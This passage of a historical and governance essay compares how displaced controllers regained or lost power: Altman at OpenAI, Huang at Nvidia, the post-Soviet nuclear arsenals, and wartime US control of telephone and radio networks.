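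These recoveries took generations. A former controller who is removed suddenly has little time to build new power and must rely mostly on what he already has.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-seeking company. The company's investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Altman sat on the board but had no shares that could protect him.

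Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

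Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees threatened in a public letter to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the removal. The staff also had a financial reason to want stability, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

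Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and provided its computing power, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. If they had left, the board would have kept its legal authority over OpenAI, but the company would have had hardly any employees.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary, took the remaining seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

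In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

### How OpenAI divided control in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

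The Foundation has more control than its share of the company alone would give it, because it appoints and can dismiss the company's directors. Its safety committee can also stop the release of an AI model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the restructuring, secured commitments on safety and governance before they let it go ahead.

The nonprofit therefore kept the formal power that its board had used in 2023. But the two boards had mostly the same members, including Altman, which made it harder for the Foundation to act as an independent check on the company. The Foundation's wealth also depended largely on the value of its shares in the company, which gave it a financial reason to avoid another crisis.

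### Eleven days at Nvidia

Nvidia is the dominant supplier of the chips that AI companies use. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and was its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026 over a scandal that raised national security questions. He owned about 3.5 percent of the company and had no shares with extra votes, so the board could have dismissed him at any time, as International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* points out.

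In practice, much of Nvidia depended on Jensen Huang. He had 60 direct reports, and an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026) thought the company had done little to prepare for a successor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* that the board had no chair and the company had no head of compliance.

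Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became the first chair of the board. On 17 November, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Hong (2026) reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that the board had also hired a search firm to find a permanent successor.

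Five days later the board changed its mind, and Huang regained his job and his board seat. Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) cites a regulatory filing that dates the decision to Sunday, 22 November. Nvidia announced it the next day, 11 days after announcing the resignation.

The table shows closing share prices from International Business Times Australia, Qazinform's *Nvidia makes Wall Street history as Jensen Huang’s returns* and AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*.

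| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | $173.73 | Last close before Nvidia announced the resignation |
| 20 November | $125.53 | Last close before the board reinstated Huang |
| 23 November | $165.05 | Nvidia announces his return |
| 4 December | $138.81 | Nvidia says its quarterly report will be late |

The shares lost 28 percent between the first two dates. On the day Huang returned, they rose 31 percent, raising Nvidia's market value from about $3 trillion to about $4 trillion. By 4 December they had lost two-thirds of that gain.

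The trillion-dollar gain cannot all be attributed to Huang's return. Nairametrics' *Nvidia market value jumps nearly $1 trillion as Huang returns as CEO* (2026) lists other reasons for the earlier fall, including a wider sell-off of technology shares and a report that regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounts. Other chipmakers also rose on 23 November, and much of the day's recovery in technology shares began before Nvidia's announcement.

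Analysts disagreed about how much Huang mattered to Nvidia. In CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value*, Dan Ives valued the shares at $300 with Huang in charge and $225 without him. Ipek Ozkardeskaya argued that customers buy Nvidia's chips, software and networking, which would remain after he left. Eleven days was too short a time to show which of them was right.

### The government's part

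In its statement on Huang's return, Nvidia said the directors had voted unanimously and were satisfied with his candour. It also said that input from senior levels of the U.S. government had made the board confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

President Donald Trump claimed more credit, saying he had persuaded the directors. He reportedly joined a board conference call to press for Huang's return, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal reveals cracks in US corporate governance*. In the same article, Fred Ashton of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, said the White House could have made the directors' job incredibly difficult if they had refused. The government decides which of Nvidia's chips may go to China, so it had leverage whether or not it made a threat.

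Investors and well-known people in the industry also wanted Huang back, and a petition for his return gathered more than 180,000 signatures. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, thought no one could know how much each of these pressures had mattered.

### What brought both men back

An analyst quoted in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) compared Huang's return with Altman's. Neither man had enough votes to overrule his board, but people outside each boardroom could seriously harm the company. Both men could also have taken their skills elsewhere. Ben Barringer, an analyst quoted in Onmanorama's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia chief executive, igniting tech surge* (2026), thought Nvidia was much better off keeping Huang than letting him join a competitor or start a new company.

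The pressure at OpenAI came mainly from employees who could work elsewhere and an investor ready to hire them. At Nvidia, it came from shareholders and the president, and news coverage of the reversal does not describe a comparable threat by staff to leave. Nvidia's directors also answered to the shareholders who were losing money, while OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors.

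Three of the four directors who had removed Altman lost their seats as part of the deal for his return. Nvidia's directors kept theirs, at least at first, though International Business Times UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* cites a report that they were discussing whether to enlarge the board or replace some members.

These cases are famous partly because the leaders returned. Travis Kalanick, a founder of the taxi company Uber, resigned as chief executive in 2017 after several large investors demanded it. He had shares with extra votes, and more than 1,000 employees signed a petition to bring him back, but he never returned. Uber's staff had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer, and the pressure to leave had come from investors. Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance expert quoted by The Straits Times, says that most American companies have clear plans for replacing a chief executive,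 and regards Nvidia as an exception.

A reversal does not always mean that oversight failed. A board may dismiss someone by mistake or on weak evidence, and pressure from employees or shareholders can correct the error. WilmerHale's conclusion partly supports this view of Altman's case. The view is harder to defend in Huang's case, because Nvidia's board reinstated him before its own investigation had finished.

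### Oversight after the leaders returned

Altman came back under closer supervision than before. He had no seat on the board for more than three months, and outside lawyers were examining his conduct. Those restrictions ended in March 2024, when he rejoined the board.

Nvidia made more lasting changes. Jones stayed on as chair, so the board now had a leader other than Huang. While Huang was away, the board had also created a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia said its teams for those subjects would report directly to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, which lets the directors get information without going through management.

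After Huang returned, Nvidia revised one of the new safeguards. It had planned for a new chief compliance officer to report to a committee of the board, but on 30 November it announced that the officer would report to Huang and the full board (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). The new heads of security and of intelligence would report to Huang. A compliance expert quoted in Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* considers it perfectly normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. Even so, the arrangement gives Huang more influence over the officer than the original plan did.

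Even after Huang returned, the board kept investigating his conduct and published criticism of the management he led. In a filing on 4 December, Nvidia disclosed serious weaknesses in its internal financial controls and said that senior management had failed to set an appropriate tone, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. The board's investigators were still examining whether Huang had broken company policy.

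Huang's directors became better able to discover problems, but they had shown that they might not keep him out if they removed him. The same was true of Altman's board in the months after his return. A chief executive who has seen his board back down has less reason to fear dismissal, even though the board has the same legal power to dismiss him as before.

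## New holders who cannot operate what they hold

A former controller is hardest to replace when nobody else can operate the technology it lost. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in the new states of Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three had custody of thousands of weapons but could not launch the long-range missiles on their soil. By the end of 1996, of the four, only Russia still had nuclear weapons.

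In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) uses archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States to reconstruct how this happened. Most of the figures below come from her account.

### What each state inherited

Strategic weapons have the range to strike a distant enemy, in this case the United States. Tactical weapons are smaller and shorter-range, for use on or near a battlefield.

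| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 176 | 104 | 81 |
| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | 40 | None |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | About 600 | 370 | None |
| Tactical weapons | About 2,600 | Uncertain | More than 100 |
| Tactical weapons gone | May 1992 | Due by July 1992 | Spring 1992 |
| Last strategic warheads gone | May 1996 | April 1995 | November 1996 |

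Other counts differ, especially for tactical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* puts the number in Belarus at 725. By any of these counts, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world.

When the Soviet Union broke up, it had about 10,000 strategic warheads. Russia was left with custody of about 67 percent of them, Ukraine 18, Kazakhstan 14 and Belarus just under 1. The sum of squared shares, a measure of concentration, therefore fell from 1 to about 0.50. Measured by launch authority instead of custody, it stayed at 1, because only Russia had the authority to launch the warheads.

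### What Russia kept

On 21 December 1991, most of the former Soviet republics agreed to keep their nuclear weapons under a single command. The authority to launch lay with Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, commander of the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of the former republics. Soviet engineers had built the missile force as one system, with communications and chains of command that led to Moscow, so the new states could not simply divide it along their borders.

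Russia also had the facilities to design and manufacture warheads, enrich uranium and dismantle old warheads, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2022). Warheads need regular maintenance, which Ukraine could not provide without Russian help.

A Ukrainian factory in Dnipro had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, and Russia still relied on it to service the ones on Russian soil. In April 1992, the head of the design bureau there suggested using this work as leverage to get Russia to maintain the warheads in Ukraine.

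Kazakhstan had uranium mines, a nuclear fuel plant and the main Soviet test site, but it could not enrich uranium or build missiles. Most officers in its missile force were Slavs, and the new government could not rely on their loyalty. In Belarus, the speaker of parliament, Stanislav Shushkevich, told deputies that "we have nothing to do with these weapons".

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a button that would let him block a launch from Ukrainian soil. The director of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could add such a button without Russia's consent.

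Researchers and diplomats disagree about whether Kravchuk had a veto over missile launches from Ukraine. Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that the veto depended entirely on one general consulting Kravchuk before obeying an order from Moscow. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses the book and includes a different account from Steven Pifer, who took part in the negotiations as a U.S. diplomat. He remembers Ukrainian officials telling the Americans that no missile would leave Ukraine unless Kravchuk also gave the order.

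Accounts also differ on who had custody of the warheads. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that Ukrainian personnel alone had looked after the warheads in storage. Budjeryn found that the guards at the storage sites had sworn loyalty to Ukraine by mid-1993, but the top missile commanders did not do so until early 1994. Ukraine could not launch a missile by itself according to either account.

### The tactical weapons leave first

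In the late 1980s, the Soviet army began secretly moving tactical weapons out of some republics. In December 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to send the rest to Russia by 1 July 1992.

These weapons worried Russia more than the missiles did. According to Polina Sinovets in the same forum, there were claims that any field commander could use them. Nobody confirmed the claims, but Russian officials may not have been sure they could stop a commander from doing so.

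In late February 1992, Kravchuk suspended the shipments. He said he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, and Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". U.S. officials thought he wanted leverage rather than the weapons, and Budjeryn thinks they were right. The shipments resumed after Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed in April on a way to verify that Russia was dismantling the warheads. Ukraine received no payment for the warheads at the time.

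### The Lisbon Protocol

The strategic weapons took longer because they were subject to START, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in July 1991 to reduce their strategic arsenals. The treaty had not come into force when the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States first wanted Russia alone to ratify it, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus insisted on joining as equals. Their position was strong because they could refuse to let inspectors in or obstruct the removal of the missiles.

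On 23 May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States and Russia. It made the three countries parties to START as successors of the Soviet Union. In exchange, they promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. That treaty recognises only five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The three countries' heads of state also signed letters promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years.

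In November 1991 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, proposed that Russia and Kazakhstan control the nuclear weapons jointly. The next spring he claimed that Kazakhstan was a temporary nuclear state. He argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear power as one that had made and exploded a weapon before 1967, and that the Soviet Union had tested its bombs in Kazakhstan since 1949. The U.S. secretary of state, James Baker, planned to tell him that no such category existed. Nazarbayev dropped the claim in May 1992, after signing a security treaty with Russia and while seeking a large investment from the American oil company Chevron.

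Belarus asked for nothing before its parliament voted in February 1993 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States later rewarded Belarus with an initial $59 million for disarmament and related projects.

### The price of Ukraine's consent

In December 1992, Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed that Ukraine owned the components of every warhead on its soil, though it did not want to control the weapons. Ownership would make Ukraine Russia's equal as a successor state and entitle it to compensation for what it gave up. Yeltsin was willing to discuss paying for the uranium in the strategic warheads, but only as a gesture of goodwill.

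A summit in September 1993 failed over the wording of one document. The Russian draft applied to all the warheads in Ukraine, while the Ukrainians wanted to limit it to those covered by START. By their reading, that limit would have excluded the 46 newest missiles, which Ukraine had built. In November, Ukraine's parliament ratified START but rejected the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Russia refused to accept the ratification as valid.

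The United States then became more closely involved, and on 14 January 1994 the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants in return for the uranium in the warheads. The United States would cover that cost and pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. A secret annex extended the compensation to the tactical weapons that had left Ukraine in 1992.

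Ukraine had also asked for a security guarantee. On 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They did not promise to defend Ukraine. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, which allowed START to come into force.

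Ukraine had more power to enforce Russia's promise of fuel than its promise about the borders. If Russia had stopped supplying fuel in 1995, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads. Once the last warhead had left, it had no such remedy if Russia broke its promise about the borders. This is a commitment problem, and Ukrainian leaders knew the assurances were weak. When they joined the treaty, they declared that an attack on Ukraine by a nuclear power would count as an extraordinary event that lets a member withdraw.

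Belarus was the last to finish removing its missiles, because its new president, Alexander Lukashenko, halted the removal in July 1995 with 18 left. He expected Belarus and Russia to unite soon, so he saw no reason to move them. Russia's defence minister travelled to Minsk to settle the matter, and the last missiles left in November 1996.

### Could Ukraine have kept a deterrent?

During the negotiations, Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that Ukraine should keep its weapons. He thought Russia might one day try to reconquer Ukraine. Russia was about three times as strong by measures such as population and industrial output, so Ukraine could not stop it with conventional forces. In his view, no Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee, which left nuclear weapons as the only reliable deterrent.

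One objection was that Russia could destroy Ukraine's arsenal in a surprise attack. Mearsheimer supposed that such an attack would eliminate every bomber and 90 percent of the 176 missiles. Ukraine would still have 18 missiles carrying 128 warheads (six on each of 13 missiles and ten on each of the other five). He concluded that Russia would not dare to attack, because it would be devastated if only 13 of those warheads reached its cities.

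The calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch the surviving missiles. Mearsheimer acknowledged that Ukraine supposedly had neither the authority nor the ability to launch them, but he cited signs that this might change. Kravchuk had hinted that Ukraine could fire the missiles it had built, Ukraine might already control the bombers, and it was developing its own command system.

Ukraine would have been in danger until that system worked. Mearsheimer expected Russia to consider a preventive war as soon as it learned that Ukraine was keeping the arsenal. He thought Russia would decide against it, because it could never rule out Ukraine exploding at least a few weapons on Russian cities. In the bargaining model, however, an expected jump in a rival's strength can make war attractive. Western opposition could have added to the danger by isolating Ukraine, as Mearsheimer warned.

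Steven Miller replied to Mearsheimer in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He wrote that the case for the weapons rested on two claims, that they would bring stability to the region and that they would give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee against Russia. He granted that both seemed convincing at first glance. Both depend on a working arsenal, so the first question is whether Ukraine had operational control of the weapons.

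Budjeryn's archival evidence suggests that almost nobody in Ukraine's leadership was planning for such an arsenal. Even the politicians who wanted to temporarily keep the 46 newest missiles saw them mainly as a political safeguard or a bargaining tool. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament and former missile commander, was an exception. He argued that a nuclear deterrent would cost less than modernising a large conventional army.

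Budjeryn found, however, that Tolubko's plan relied on close cooperation with Russia, because Ukraine had neither the money nor the time to develop a nuclear programme alone. Tolubko also wanted the weapons to deter the United States rather than Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would agree to operate the weapons jointly only if Ukraine entered a close political and military union with it. Such a union would have required Ukraine to give up much of the independence that Mearsheimer wanted the weapons to protect.

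Without Russia, Ukraine would also have needed to invest heavily in facilities such as a nuclear fuel cycle while its economy was shrinking. Pifer adds that keeping the weapons would have blocked large Western aid programmes, Western support for loans from the International Monetary Fund and Ukraine's partnership with the United States.

With enough money and several years, Ukraine might still have used its scientific know-how to build a working deterrent. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that this know-how was a more important asset than the missiles Ukraine inherited. But Ukraine would have needed Russian maintenance and Western loans in the meantime, either of which could have been withheld.

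### How the judgment changed after 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. In March, Ukraine invoked the consultations provided for in the Budapest Memorandum, but they did not reverse the annexation. That same month, *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Mearsheimer's article prescient. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, many more people concluded that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons.

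Mearsheimer was right that Russia might attack and that the West would not promise to defend Ukraine. But he also predicted that Ukraine would probably keep its weapons whatever other states did, and it gave them up within three years. Russia's invasions made a deterrent look more valuable, but they provided no new evidence that Ukraine could have operated one in the 1990s.

Budjeryn still thinks disarmament was the right decision for Ukraine as well as for the world, according to a review of her book in Current (2023). She argues that if Ukraine had kept some of the weapons, it would have had less money and fewer friends in the 1990s, and would be a different country today. Pifer agrees but concedes that the negotiations might have ended differently if Ukraine's leaders had seriously expected a Russian invasion. Budjeryn found little sign that they did.

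Others question whether the weapons would have protected Ukraine even if they had worked. Kritik Bakış's 2026 essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that nuclear deterrence is failing more generally and gives a Ukrainian operation as an example. The example weakens the claim that a nuclear power is safe from every attack, but it is less relevant to a full-scale invasion, which threatens a state's survival and gives it a stronger reason to use its weapons.

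### Why four possible successors became one

Russia had the means to launch the nuclear weapons and most of the know-how to maintain them. Within weeks of the Soviet collapse, foreign governments also accepted it as the Soviet Union's successor in the United Nations Security Council and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had custody of the weapons on their territory, which let them delay the weapons' removal and demand something in return. Ukraine used this power the most and gained the most from it, while Belarus hardly used it.

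Another explanation is that the new states didn't want nuclear weapons. Ukraine and Belarus had both declared in 1990 that they intended to become nuclear-free, largely because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. But in Ukraine this preference also came from how the weapons were controlled. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft Ukraine's declaration, explained that Ukraine's nuclear forces would always be linked to Russia's: "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence." He wanted to give up custody of the weapons because Russia would keep operational control.

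Shared control would have required the fewest changes. In December 1991, Baker said that the United States wanted a single authority over the weapons but would accept one that decided collectively. If Russia had allowed Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to install a reliable way of blocking a launch, firing the missiles on their soil would have required more than one government's consent. None of the three would have needed its own warhead industry, though someone would still have had to maintain the weapons.

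To keep an independent arsenal, each state would have needed its own command system, loyal officers and a way to maintain and eventually replace its warheads. Self-contained nuclear forces in each republic might have made this feasible, but the Soviet Union had deliberately avoided building them.

Other states would also have had to tolerate a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Two senior U.S. officials, Brent Scowcroft and Dick Cheney, at first welcomed the idea of nuclear weapons outside Russia as a way to break up the old Soviet arms complex, so this was more plausible than it later seemed. Mearsheimer likewise wanted the United States to treat Ukraine as a legitimate heir to the arsenal rather than as a new nuclear state. Recognition would have removed the threat of isolation and given Ukraine more time, but Ukraine still would not have been able to launch the weapons.

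The tactical nuclear weapons may have come closest to giving their new holders real control, since Russia was unsure whether it could stop a local commander from using them. Russia removed them from Ukraine within five months of the Soviet collapse, before Ukraine had worked out what to ask for in return.

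## Temporary state control of communications networks

In July 1918, the U.S. government took over the country's telephone lines and assigned the Post Office to run them. The Post Office lacked the staff to operate them, so it left the telephone companies' managers in charge. A year later, the government returned the lines to the companies.

The government has also held two other communications networks under arrangements meant to be temporary. The Navy controlled the country's radio stations from 1917 to 1920, and the Commerce Department oversaw the Internet's naming system until 2016. All three networks ended up mostly in private hands, but they differed in who could block decisions afterwards.

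### The telephone takeover

In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo (2013) describe how close the United States came to permanent government ownership of its telephones. By 1913, the United States was the only major country with a privately owned telephone system. Albert Burleson, who became postmaster general that year, wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph lines, but made little progress until the First World War.

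On 2 July 1918, a House committee held a hearing on a bill to let the president take control of the lines. The only witnesses were Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of government ownership. They warned of spies and of a strike by telegraph operators. After President Woodrow Wilson endorsed the bill, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4.

Supporters presented the bill as a precaution, and Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph operators went on strike. The union had called off its strike by the time he signed the bill, but he used the power six days later. Government control began at the end of July and, under the law, had to end when the country ratified a peace treaty.

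Theodore Vail was president of AT&T, the largest telephone company and owner of the Bell System. He reportedly told colleagues on the way to meet Burleson that he had never felt so helpless. But Burleson needed Vail's help and soon treated him as a confidential adviser. Burleson ordered the companies' staff to carry on with their jobs, and in December he gave day-to-day authority to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

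In October, Burleson had also approved a generous contract with AT&T. The government would pay the company's taxes, keep its property in repair and maintain its dividend of $8 a share. Janson and Yoo conclude that this effectively guaranteed AT&T its previous rate of return while the government took all the risk.

Burleson could overrule an owner when he wanted to. The Commercial Cable Company refused to run its undersea cables jointly with those of its main rival, Western Union, so he put Western Union in charge of the cables. He later removed the Commercial Cable Company's officers and directors from any supervision of the business. He had no reason to do the same at AT&T, because he and Vail both wanted a single national telephone system.

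Burleson introduced an installation fee that AT&T had long wanted, raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and then raised local rates, although customers had hoped that a government without shareholders would charge less. The increases came to about $50 million and partly reflected wartime inflation, as AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919.

State regulators normally set local rates, and they obtained court orders against $16 million of the increases in ten states. On 2 June 1919, the Supreme Court overturned those orders by 8 votes to 1, ruling that the war power allowed the federal government to set the rates. The network still lost money. Under the contract, the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

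By then, almost nobody except Burleson wanted government control to continue. The states wanted their power over rates back. Unions expected better wages from private companies than from Burleson, who considered strikes against the government illegitimate. Vail and the head of the independent companies' association had asked Congress in May to return the lines. On 11 July Wilson signed a law returning them, and government control ended at midnight on 31 July. The law kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four more months, which gave the companies time to seek state approval.

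### What AT&T gained

AT&T ended the year with higher rates, its installation fee and a weaker political opponent. Janson and Yoo note that the unpopular rate increases and the strikes discredited government ownership, which never again came close to adoption. John and Laborie say the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project also helped to discredit the idea.

Janson and Yoo also regard Burleson as a significant cause of the telephone industry's return to monopoly, which historians usually blame on the economics of telephone networks or on weak antitrust enforcement. In 1913, when independent companies had 45 percent of the national market, AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by promising, in the Kingsbury Commitment, to stop buying competing telephone companies. Bell's purchases of telephone lines dropped over the next three years but jumped in 1918, when Burleson ordered competing companies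 to plan mergers. He approved 34 mergers. By 1934, Bell had 80 percent of the market.

The timing supports them, but it does not show how much of the change Burleson caused. Bell's purchases had already risen in 1917, and they fell again in 1919 and 1920. Many independents also wanted to sell because competing with Bell in the same towns was expensive. Bell was already dominant by value of property. A document from the time in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* values the Bell System at $1.2 billion and all other telephone companies at no more than $400 million, which gives Bell at least three-quarters of the total.

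National market share also doesn't show changes in local competition. From 1917, the Justice Department let Bell buy a competitor if Bell sold the same number of telephone connections to independents elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Such a trade left Bell's national share unchanged, but it could turn two towns with two telephone companies each into two local monopolies.

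Burleson could not keep the telephones under government control, but the U.S. Congress later adopted much of his merger policy. In June 1919, he asked Congress to let telephone and telegraph companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed this for telephone companies. The commission had to hold a public hearing on each merger and notify the governors of the states affected. If it found that a merger would benefit customers and be in the public interest, federal laws against such mergers no longer applied. According to Broadband Breakfast, the commission approved 271 of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934.

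The independents had asked for this law, so Burleson was only partly responsible for it. AT&T remained dominant until later antitrust cases.

State regulators lost their power for a year but then gained lasting protection from the Communications Act of 1934, which kept the federal regulator out of local rates. The Supreme Court had already allowed federal control of similar railway rates, but Janson and Yoo think Burleson's disregard for the states probably made lawmakers and judges less willing to give the federal government such power over telephones. Corporate control of the industry became more concentrated, but each state still controlled its own local prices.

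### The Navy's radio network

Wilson took over radio under an act of 1912 that let the president seize stations in wartime. The Navy took control in April 1917, the day after the United States entered the war. It added more than 50 commercial stations to its own network, closed the others and ordered amateurs to take down their antennas.

Unlike the Post Office, the Navy had its own operators and engineers. The Bureau of Engineering's *Engineering Bureau WWI* describes how the bureau designed and maintained radio equipment for almost all government and merchant ships using American ports, except the Army's.

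The Navy also bought much of what it had seized. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, writes that officials wanted to remove British influence from American radio and used wartime necessity to justify buying stations. One seller was American Marconi, a subsidiary of Britain's Marconi company and the only important American radio operator before the war. By the end of the war, the government owned practically all the shore stations except Marconi's powerful transatlantic ones, according to a 1922 article in *Radio Broadcast*.

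Patents had been a bigger obstacle than stations. The best vacuum tubes, which amplify weak signals, used inventions that belonged to different companies, so nobody could legally make them without an agreement among the owners. The Navy promised to protect its suppliers from lawsuits, which let each use the others' inventions. When the Supreme Court ruled that existing law did not protect the suppliers, Congress changed the law so that patent owners could sue only the government. This solved the problem during the war, but manufacturers had no such protection when they sold to the public.

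Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted to keep control of radio permanently. In December 1918, he asked a House committee to revive a bill that would have given the Navy a monopoly. One congressman accused him of buying stations with public money after the committee had refused to approve such a purchase. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress, and the Navy had antagonised radio companies and amateurs. On 16 January 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill.

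### The founding of RCA

If the Navy could not keep control of radio, it at least wanted to prevent the British from gaining it. The Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that could send radio signals reliably across an ocean, gave the Navy a chance to do so. British Marconi had offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and wanted exclusive use of the technology.

On 7 April 1919, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors and asked them not to sell a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop. Owen Young, one of the directors, became convinced that the sale would be unpatriotic, according to the Radio Broadcast article. General Electric gave up its only large customer and then asked the Navy what to do with the machine. The solution was to form a new American company to operate it.

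General Electric's patent lawyer and a naval officer drafted a government charter for the company. According to Howeth, the Navy would have asked Congress to give the company a monopoly on long-distance radio, and in return the company would have licensed its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels liked the plan but would not sign without consulting the cabinet and Congress. General Electric decided not to wait and went ahead without the charter, so the company never received an official monopoly and never had to license its patents.

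British Marconi sold its shares in its American subsidiary to General Electric in September 1919, though no law required it to. Hooper had told the subsidiary's managers that foreign control had to end, and the directors in London thought Congress might ban it. They also faced a new competitor that had the alternator and the Navy's support. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October and took over American Marconi's business the next month.

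Most of American Marconi's staff kept their jobs, and its general manager became RCA's president, but control of the network passed from London to General Electric. RCA's articles required its directors to be American citizens and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the votes. At RCA's invitation, Wilson appointed Bullard to present the government's views at board meetings.

### Who held the radio patents

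General Electric and RCA still lacked many of the patents needed for a complete radio system. Over the next two years, they made agreements with the other main American patent holders: AT&T in July 1920, the United Fruit Company in March 1921 and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse in June 1921. The table traces eight important patents or groups of patents.

| Patents | Holder before the takeover | Who controlled them at the end of 1921 |
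|---|---|---|
| Two-element vacuum tube | American Marconi | RCA and its partners |
| Three-element vacuum tube | AT&T | RCA and its partners |
| Alexanderson alternator | General Electric | RCA and its partners |
| Feedback circuit | The inventor Edwin Armstrong | RCA and its partners |
| Heterodyne reception | National Electric Signaling | RCA and its partners |
| Greenleaf Pickard's inventions | Wireless Specialty Apparatus | RCA and its partners |
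| Poulsen arc transmitter | Federal Telegraph | U.S. government |
| German patents | German companies | U.S. government |

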